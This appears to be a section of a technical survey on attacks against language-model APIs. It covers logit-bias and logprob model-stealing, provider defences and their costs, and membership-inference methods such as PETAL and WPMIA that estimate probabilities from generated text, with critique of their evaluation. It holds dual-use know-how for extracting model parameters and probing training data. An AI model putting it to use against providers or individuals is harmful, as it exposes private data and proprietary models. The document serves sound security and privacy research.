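A model's hidden width limits how many linearly independent logit vectors it can produce at one position. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) looks for a similar limit across longer texts. It considers a table with a row for each opening of a text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each cell contains that token's logit after the opening and continuation. Because the continuations pass through all the model's layers, the hidden width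 alone doesn't limit how many linearly independent rows the table can have.

If the table has low rank, each row is a weighted sum of a small number of other rows. The paper measures how closely a low-rank table can approximate the real one. The approximation is better when the singular values, which measure the importance of each independent direction, decrease faster. If the i-th value falls as 1/i^α with α above one half, any chosen accuracy can be reached with a fixed number of directions, however large the table becomes.

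*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) weights this approximation by how likely the model is to produce each text. It tests this on the open model OLMo2-1b and studies whether one can efficiently learn a model with this property.

The suffix scores in the John Doe example belong to a table of this kind, with "John Doe lives in Liverpool" as a row and ", England" as a column. In principle, an outsider could estimate some of these scores from others and so make fewer queries. However, the error for one rare name could be large even if the average error over the table is small.

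### The providers' responses

In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped users from combining its "echo" option with logprobs. Echo returned the submitted text, and with logprobs switched on, it also returned a score for every token of that text, so a user could score a whole sentence in one query.

Carlini and colleagues built a working attack in November 2023 and notified the affected providers in December, according to their blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google restricted the combined use of logit bias and logprobs after the 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so this attack didn't work on its models.

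OpenAI customers noticed the change. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user who had relied on a bias of 100 to bring chosen tokens into the returned logprobs first thought the setting had stopped working. The bias still affected the output but no longer changed the logprobs. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, users could now get 20 logprobs instead of five but could no longer ban the top tokens to see the ones below them.

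This made the attack more expensive but didn't stop it. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the best bisection method needed about 15 times as many queries per token as the method that used five logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues point out that someone could pay once to map the space of possible distributions and publish the map, and later users would then need only a few thousand tokens per distribution. The map would become outdated as soon as the provider changed the model's last layer.

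### What each defence blocks and costs

| Defence | What it blocks | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | All the searches in this section | Control over which words appear |
| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | Searches that promote a token | Finer control than a ban |
| Return logprobs without the bias | The fast methods, but not bisection | The probabilities after their own changes |
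| Return fewer logprobs | Direct reading of less likely tokens | Information about the model's uncertainty |
| Add noise or round | Precise measurement | Accuracy |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | Collection of full distributions | Heavy but legitimate use |
| Monitor queries | Attacks with a recognisable pattern | Some privacy, and access after false alarms |

Carlini and colleagues say that a list of banned tokens would prevent their attack, but this is true only if the returned logprobs ignore the ban. Otherwise, banning a token with probability p raises the top token's logprob by −log(1 − p). An attacker can calculate p from this increase, just as they could if they lowered the token's logit by 1 instead of banning it. For example, if Liverpool has probability 0.05, banning it would raise London's probability from 0.5 to 0.526.

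Returning fewer logprobs protects some information better than other information. Morris and colleagues found that their prompt recovery worked poorly until it had almost the entire distribution. But *What do your logits know?* (2026), which studies answers to yes-or-no questions about images, finds that even moderate sets of top logits contain information unrelated to the answer. Its examples suggest that these logits could leak sensitive details of an uploaded image even when the question isn't about them. A limit of 20 logprobs also doesn't protect a memorised name that is among the 20 most likely tokens.

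Noise added as a defense has to stay the same when a user repeats a query, because averaging 100 answers with fresh noise would reduce the noise tenfold. Carlini and colleagues tested consistent noise and found, as expected, that more protection made the outputs less useful. Storing Llama 7B's weights at 8 or 4 bits also makes its outputs less exact, but this did not hinder their measurement of the model's width.

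Rounding mainly affects methods that depend on small changes in logprobs. If an interface rounded logprobs to the nearest 0.125, lowering the logit of a token with a probability below about 0.1 would usually leave the top token's rounded value unchanged. Bisection would still work, because it depends only on which token the model outputs. To disrupt it, the provider would have to add noise before the model chooses a token, which could make the text worse for everyone.

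Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting biased queries per prompt to one-fifth of the model's hidden width, or 819 queries for a width of 4,096. This prevents an outsider from collecting enough logits to measure the width, but an attacker can still score 64 one-token names within the limit, because even simple bisection needs only 768 queries. The provider would also have to count queries across all accounts, since an attacker could open several, and keeping such records is a privacy risk. Monitoring has similar problems, and Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade existing detection systems.

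A developer could instead change the model. Carlini and colleagues propose adding random directions to the last layer to make the model appear wider, and they made the small GPT-2 appear to have a width of 1,024. This hides the width but leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, so it wouldn't stop anyone from scoring names. A developer could also use a different last layer, one whose logits can vary in as many ways as the vocabulary has tokens. Outsiders then couldn't fill in missing logits, but they could still measure the tokens on a short list, and the developer would have to train a new model.

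Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should consider keeping logit bias and logprobs available, even though attackers can use them, because customers can also use them to check which model they are paying for. The check works because different models have different spaces of possible outputs. In their tests, an output from one checkpoint of Pythia 70M fit that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after it. If a provider's logits change while the space stays the same, the cause may be a new hidden prompt or a partial update.

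### What interfaces offer in 2026

| Provider | Logprobs | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Number varies by model, according to users | Still documented on the help page in July 2026 |
| Google | Older models only, according to users | Restricted in combination with logprobs in early 2024 |
| Anthropic | Setting ignored in its OpenAI-compatible interface | Not offered as of March 2024 |

OpenAI's help page explains logit bias with an example for GPT-3.5 Turbo but doesn't list the newer models that accept it. Nazir and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's interface offered logit bias, deterministic output and the top token's logprob, which is all the bisection formula requires. The entries for Google and Anthropic in the last column date from 2024 and may no longer apply.

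An outsider has to test each model separately by putting a bias of 100 on an unlikely token and checking whether the model outputs it. If it doesn't, and the interface returns no logprobs either, the outsider can still estimate some probabilities by sampling the model's output repeatedly.

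## Estimating probabilities from generated text alone

If an interface returns no logprobs and accepts no logit bias, an outsider can still estimate a word's probability by submitting the same prompt many times and counting how often the word comes next. Accurate estimates take many samples, so several methods use public models to improve estimates made from only a few. These models measure how close the target's generated words are to the word of interest, whereas BERT, in the sampler, proposes words for the target to score.

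### How many samples a probability takes

For a word with probability p, the estimate from n samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p) / (np))

Estimating a probability of 0.01 with a relative error of 10% takes 0.99/(0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900 samples, and halving the error takes four times as many. For a probability of 0.001, the same relative error takes about 100,000 samples. A 95% chance of seeing such a word at least once takes about 3,000 samples, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If a word hasn't appeared in 3,000 samples, its probability is probably below 0.001, but the outsider can't tell how far below.

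The words that appear in the samples form a candidate set, and the samples also give a rough idea of how much of the probability that set covers. A standard method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the total probability of the unseen words by dividing the number of words seen exactly once by the number of samples. If 12 words appear exactly once in 100 samples, the unseen words hold roughly 12% of the probability.

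The outsider can estimate a phrase's probability one word at a time, by repeatedly prompting the model with the preceding words and counting how often the next word follows. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole phrase. For a ten-word phrase in which each word has a probability of 0.1, estimating each word's probability with a relative error of 10% takes 900 samples, or 9,000 in total, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. Counting occurrences of the whole phrase is impractical because it appears only about once in ten billion samples.

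To score a word for a gap, the outsider estimates how often the target generates it after the prefix and how often the suffix then follows. In the first section's example, Liverpool has a probability of 0.002 after "John Doe lives in", so measuring it to within 10% takes about 50,000 samples. For the suffix, the outsider submits "John Doe lives in Liverpool" and counts how often ", England" follows. At a probability of 0.15, the same precision takes about 570 samples. This second count works for any town, even one that BERT suggested and the target almost never generates. A masked model can therefore still supply candidates under text-only access, but ranking the rare ones takes many samples because of the first count.

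### When rough estimates are enough

Answering a question about a large collection of texts takes far fewer samples per word. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) tests whether someone built a model from a particular open model. Language models memorize texts from late in training slightly better than those from early on. If the suspect model descends from the open one, its logprobs for the open model's training texts should therefore correlate with their training order. An unrelated model's logprobs should not, because developers shuffle the texts.

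The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test uses up to a million short passages. With access to probabilities, the test gave strong evidence for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. Kuditipudi and colleagues then simulated text-only access by estimating each token's probability from the model's predictions. They still obtained low p-values with a single query per estimate.

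One sample gives almost no information about a single word's probability, but its error is unrelated to the training order, so the errors largely cancel over many passages. The errors still weaken the measured correlation. If the true logprobs have a correlation of 0.02 with the training order, and the rough estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the true logprobs, the measured correlation would be about 0.01, and equally strong evidence would take four times as many passages. A developer with a whole training set has enough passages for this, but someone who wants to know about a single letter has only its few words as evidence.

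### Comparing sampled continuations with the original

SaMIA, described in *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaneko, Ma and colleagues, 2024), tests whether a text was in a model's training data by giving the model the first half and measuring how much of the second half it reproduces. The model writes ten continuations, and the score is the average share of the second half's words that appear in a continuation.

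If John Doe's text ends with "breeds herons in Leeds", the continuation "keeps herons near Leeds" contains two of those four words and "works in London" contains one, so the average fraction of matching words is 0.375.

Kaneko and colleagues justify the score with the law of large numbers, by which the frequency of any exact text approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. But the score measures word overlap, so a continuation with the right words in the wrong order gets the maximum score, and common words like "in" raise the score whether or not the model has memorised anything. In their tests, the AUC stopped improving after about five continuations, far too few to estimate the probability of a long ending.

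On WikiMIA, SaMIA's average AUC was between 0.60 and 0.66 for four open models. The loss test, which needs logprobs, scored between 0.55 and 0.66. Some of SaMIA's success may come from its long continuations (up to 1,024 tokens), since a longer continuation is more likely to contain words from the original ending. When Kaneko and colleagues instead measured the share of each continuation's words that appeared in the original ending, the AUC fell to 0.51 for one model and 0.54 for another.

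### PETAL and its public surrogate

*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li et al., 2025) points out another problem with long continuations. If the text begins "Donald Trump is a president" and the model continues "Donald" with "Duck", the rest of the continuation will be about a cartoon character. The paper's method, PETAL, therefore gives the target model the true text up to each position and uses only the next token it generates.

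PETAL needs just one token per position, which it compares with the true one. "Love" and "like" are close in meaning, so if the target generates "like" where the text has "love", the target probably gave "love" a fairly high probability too. A public surrogate model provides the conversion from similarity to probability:

1. At each position in the text, the surrogate generates a token. The outsider records its similarity to the true token and the surrogate's logprob for the true token.
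2. The outsider fits a straight line to these pairs.
3. At each position, the target generates a token, and the outsider measures its similarity to the true token.
4. The line converts each similarity into an estimated logprob, and the average of these gives an estimated perplexity.

For the true token t and the generated token t̂, the estimate is

log p̃(t) = β × sim(t, t̂) + α

Suppose the slope β is 4 and the intercept α is −5. If the target continues "John Doe breeds" with "birds", and "birds" has a similarity of 0.6 to the true word, "herons", the estimated logprob is −2.6, a probability of 0.07. If the target generates "herons" itself, the similarity is 1 and the estimate is −1, a probability of 0.37. (These numbers are invented.)

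The surrogate in the main experiments is GPT-2 XL, an autoregressive model. The similarities come from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public BERT-type encoder that turns each token into a list of numbers. On WikiMIA, the average correlation between similarity and logprob was 0.765. Four quite different public models gave slopes between 3.47 and 3.83, and He and colleagues conclude that the surrogate doesn't have to resemble the target.

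### How much of the score comes from the surrogate

If every text used the same line, PETAL would simply rank texts by their average similarity, and the surrogate would make no difference to the ranking. But PETAL fits a new line for each text. A least-squares line always passes through the average of its points, so

α = L̄ − β s̄

where L̄ is the surrogate's average logprob for the true tokens and s̄ is the average similarity of its generated tokens. If s̄ₜ is the average similarity of the target's tokens, the average estimated logprob is

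β s̄ₜ + α = L̄ + β (s̄ₜ − s̄)

PETAL's score is the surrogate's logprob plus a correction for how much closer the target's guesses are to the actual text than the surrogate's. If both models guess equally well, the score is just the surrogate's logprob, which contains no information about the target's training data. PETAL in effect adds the surrogate's logprob, whereas a reference-model test subtracts the other model's, so easy texts still tend to look like members of the training data.

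This may help explain why PETAL's results are so close to those of the ordinary loss test. On WikiMIA, PETAL's AUC was 0.64 for Pythia, 0.62 for OPT, 0.58 for Llama 2 and 0.60 for Falcon, and the loss test's AUC was within 0.01 of PETAL's on each model. On two models that other developers had fine-tuned, PETAL reached 0.87 and 0.74, compared with 0.86 and 0.75 for the loss test. Earlier text-only tests, which check whether small changes to the prompt alter the output, were close to chance on WikiMIA.

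PETAL is cheap to run. Scoring a 128-token text takes 127 queries and about 8,300 tokens, because each query includes all the text before the position being scored. He et al. give a price of $0.003 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, but they appear to assume that scoring only half the positions cuts the number of tokens by three quarters. They score the later half, where the prompts are longest, so the number falls by only about a quarter. At the price per token that their figure implies, scoring that half would cost about $0.009 and scoring every position $0.012.

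### Spreading each sample over similar words

Niu and colleagues draw several words at each position instead of one. In their method, WPMIA, each sampled word counts partly towards the words it resembles. The estimate for a word x in context c, from M sampled words x̂₁ … x̂ₘ, is

p̂(x | c) = (1/M) Σ K(x, x̂ⱼ), with K(x, x̂) = exp[(cos(x, x̂) − 1)/τ]

Here cos is the similarity between two words, measured with the same encoder as PETAL, and τ sets how far the weight spreads. An exact match has a similarity of 1 and gets full weight. WPMIA works with whole words, so the outsider doesn't need to know how the target splits text into tokens.

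The following example uses ten samples after "John Doe breeds", with invented similarities to "herons" and a τ of 0.2.

| Sampled word | Times drawn | Similarity to "herons" | Weight per draw | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| herons | 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| birds | 4 | 0.6 | 0.135 | 0.541 |
| dogs | 3 | 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.149 |
| new | 2 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

The weights add up to 1.71, so the estimate is 0.171, compared with 0.1 from counting exact matches. If the one draw of "herons" had been "birds" instead, counting would give zero, which has no logarithm. Niu and colleagues add 10⁻⁸ to every estimate to avoid this, but the logprob would still drop from −2.3 to −18.4. With the spread weights, it would drop only from −1.8 to −2.5.

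### What smoothing costs

The spread weights do not form a probability distribution. If the target always answers "birds", that word gets a score of 1, each word with a similarity of 0.6 to it gets 0.135, and each word with a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.011. If 50,000 words had a similarity of about 0.1, their scores would add up to about 555 instead of 1. Dividing by the total would make the scores sum to 1 but leave nearly all the weight on words that have little to do with the answer.

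More samples don't solve this problem. As their number grows, an ordinary count approaches the word's true probability, but the smoothed score approaches an average of similarities. Suppose the target has memorised that John Doe lives in Liverpool and always generates that answer. If Leeds has a similarity of 0.7 to Liverpool, its score stays at 0.22 however many samples the outsider draws. Liverpool still ranks first here, but a town that resembles many of the target's answers can outscore one the target generates more often.

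Estimation error matters less for membership inference, because the outsider only needs members to score higher on average than non-members. An error that affects both groups equally doesn't change the ranking. Someone who wants to recover a redacted name or an accurate distribution needs exact counts and all the samples they take.

### Comparing scores after different prefixes

Smoothing doesn't improve the basic likelihood test either. The table shows the AUCs from Niu and colleagues' experiments with Pythia 6.9B on WikiMIA texts of three lengths.

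| Method | Samples per word | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, from the target's logprobs | None | 0.635 | 0.600 | 0.652 |
| PETAL | 1 | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.652 |
| Exact matches | 100 | 0.599 | 0.580 | 0.651 |
| Smoothed matches | 100 | 0.588 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| Exact matches with two prefixes | 300 | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.755 |
| Smoothed matches with two prefixes (WPMIA) | 300 | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.847 |

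Without prefixes, smoothing made the results slightly worse. Most of WPMIA's success comes from the prefixes, which are other texts that the outsider places in front of the one being tested. WPMIA estimates the text's average log-probability three times, once with no prefix (LL₀), once after seven texts known to be non-members (LLₙ) and once after seven known members (LLₘ). The score is

S = (LLₙ − LLₘ) / LL₀

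The method relies on an earlier finding that non-member prefixes usually lower the likelihood of members more than that of non-members. For example, a member with an LL₀ of −2.0, an LLₙ of −2.4 and an LLₘ of −1.9 scores (−2.4 + 1.9)/−2.0 = 0.25. A non-member with corresponding values of −3.0, −2.9 and −3.2 scores (−2.9 + 3.2)/−3.0 = −0.1, so the member ranks higher.

SimMIA, a 2026 method by Yi and Li, also samples one word at a time and uses a non-member prefix. For each word, it divides the estimate made with the prefix by the estimate made without it, then averages these ratios over the text. The estimate is either the frequency of exact matches or the average similarity. Niu and colleagues object that a single ratio with a small denominator can dominate the average. If a word appears once in 100 samples without the prefix and five times with it, its ratio is 5, and most of that may be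 due to chance. When they computed WPMIA's score as an average of ratios for each word, its AUC fell to about 0.5. WPMIA avoids the problem by averaging the log-probabilities over the whole text before dividing.

### Tests on commercial models

Niu and colleagues tested three commercial models on WikiMIA-25, a newer benchmark by Yi and Li. They used ten samples per word and prefix setting. The table also shows SimMIA's results with exact matches.

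| Model | WPMIA's AUC | Members WPMIA found at 5% FPR | Members SimMIA found at 5% FPR | Total cost of WPMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% | 73.3% | $267 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% | 30.2% | $78 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.663 | 22.1% | 6.2% | $241 |

On average, WPMIA found 42.0% of members, but the share varied widely between models, and on GPT-5-Chat the simpler SimMIA found more. The test set had 120 members and 120 non-members, and about 113 of each remained after the researchers took the prefixes from it. At a false-positive rate of 5%, only five non-members can be misclassified, and each member found changes the share by almost a percentage point. The AUC for Claude has a standard error of about 0.04, so WPMIA's lead over SimMIA on that model, 0.663 against 0.657, means little. He and colleagues had earlier tested PETAL on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and Gemini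 1.5 Flash, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61.

WPMIA needs 3 × M × L queries for a text of L words, where M is the number of samples per word. With ten samples per word, the 7,898 words in the test texts took about 237,000 queries, or roughly 1,050 per text. The cost per text was about $1.18 for GPT-5-Chat, $1.07 for Claude and $0.35 for Gemini. Ten samples per word is very few for this method. On Pythia 6.9B with 32-token texts from WikiMIA, the average AUC was 0.683 with ten samples and 0.845 with 100. Using 100 samples for GPT-5-Chat would raise the cost of the experiment to about $2,700.

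### Membership or date

It is doubtful whether these results show membership at all, because WikiMIA's members are older than its non-members (see the section on masked-model substitutions). He et al. acknowledge this objection but argue that telling members from later non-members has practical uses. It may help someone who wants to know how recent a model's training data is. It doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether that data included a particular letter, because the letters to compare it with would be from the same period.

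Several of the papers' own results suggest that the tests partly detect a text's date. He and colleagues ran the tests on a paraphrased version of WikiMIA, and no test's AUC changed by more than about 0.01. They take this as a sign that paraphrasing is a poor defence. But Duan and colleagues found that replacing 5% of a member's tokens usually made it look like a non-member. If the tests on WikiMIA depended on memorised wording, paraphrasing should have weakened them, since it changes a text's wording but not its subject or date.

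A second sign is the poor result of the reference-model test in the same paper. He and colleagues subtracted the target's perplexity from GPT-2 XL's and got an AUC between 0.40 and 0.50. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so it probably has higher perplexity on articles about events in 2023 than on older ones, just as the targets do, and subtracting would remove much of that difference. The poor result may also come from using raw perplexities instead of their logarithms, because hard texts can then have large differences just because both perplexities are high.

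WPMIA's prefixes raise the same suspicion. On WikiMIA, the member prefix consists of old articles and the non-member prefix of new ones, so a text that becomes more likely after the old articles may simply be old itself. Niu and colleagues tried other prefixes for the 32-token texts on Pythia 6.9B:

| Prefixes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Correct WikiMIA members and non-members | 0.848 |
| 2 of 14 in the wrong group | 0.798 |
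| 6 of 14 in the wrong group | 0.487 |
| Correctly labelled code from GitHub | 0.565 |
| Generated by language models | 0.753 |

The GitHub prefixes had the right membership labels but barely worked. Niu and colleagues conclude that prefixes must come from a similar kind of text. That may be true, but a test that detects the date would give the same result, because code from GitHub provides little information about the date of a Wikipedia article.

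On the strictly filtered version of MIMIR, where members and non-members are not split by date, WPMIA had no such advantage. Its average AUC for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia was 0.731, slightly below the loss test's 0.744. Getting this result from text alone is an achievement, but this version of MIMIR has its own differences between members and non-members. *CheckMIABench* would be a better test because its members and non-members come from the same shuffled data. If WPMIA still worked there with prefixes from the same data, date differences could not explain its success.

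The labels for commercial models are also uncertain because developers don't publish their training data. Researchers have to infer membership from dates and from what such models usually train on. He and colleagues used March 2024 as the dividing line for their commercial models and concede that this setup may not be perfect. A high AUC for GPT-5-Chat could mean that the model has memorised many older Wikipedia articles, that it is good at recognising recent events, or both.

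Kuditipudi and colleagues' provenance test avoids this problem because the training data is randomly shuffled, so a text's date can't explain a correlation with its place in the training order. Generated text therefore does contain some evidence of training, though this evidence may be too weak to classify a single text.

In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) try to reduce the effect of the date by testing for a person or organisation instead of a text. They give the model a few facts about someone, ask questions modelled on police interviews, and use a classifier to measure how similar the answers are. For people, the AUC reached 0.97. The method needs only generated text but doesn't estimate probabilities, and a positive result doesn't show which document the information came from.

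### What temperature and cut-offs do to the counts

Even an accurate count measures the interface's output distribution, which may differ from the model's own. A temperature T divides every logit by T before the softmax, so the outsider samples from

q(i) ∝ p(i)^(1/T)

In the first section's three-token example, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so counting outputs would make the third token look less than a fifth as likely as it is. An outsider who knows the temperature T can recover the original probabilities by raising each frequency to the power T and dividing by the total. But small frequencies have large relative errors, and at a temperature of zero the correction is impossible because the model always gives the same answer.

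A cut-off, such as nucleus sampling or Kaneko and colleagues' limit to the 50 most likely tokens, permanently loses information. As with an incomplete candidate set, the remaining tokens' frequencies are too high, but the ratios between them stay correct.

PETAL is fairly insensitive to these settings. With nucleus sampling, its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.61 on Pythia and changed by at most 0.01 on three other models. This makes sense because PETAL uses only the rough meaning of one token per position. An outsider who wants the actual probabilities, however, has to find out the settings first.

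Two papers from 2023 show how to infer a model's decoding settings from its output: *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, by Naseh and colleagues, and *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, by Ippolito and colleagues. The simplest case is a fixed cut-off on the number of tokens. If several open-ended prompts each yield exactly 40 different next tokens in thousands of samples, the interface is probably sampling from the top 40. With nucleus sampling, the number of different tokens changes from prompt to prompt, because the cut-off depends on the tokens' total probability.

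The temperature is harder to infer because the outsider needs to know the original probabilities of at least two tokens. For tokens i and j,

T = log(p(i)/p(j)) / log(q(i)/q(j))

A prompt with a predictable distribution, or a public model that closely resembles the target, can supply the original probabilities. If two tokens have original probabilities of 0.67 and 0.24 and sampled frequencies of 0.87 and 0.12, the natural logarithms of the original and sampled ratios are about 1 and 2, so the temperature is about 0.5. If the public model is wrong about the original ratio, the estimated temperature will be wrong too, and the counts alone can't reveal the error.

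Niu and colleagues asked the commercial chat models for the next word and instructed them to return only a single word or punctuation mark. A model's response to this request may differ from how it would continue the text on its own, and correcting for temperature cannot remove this difference.
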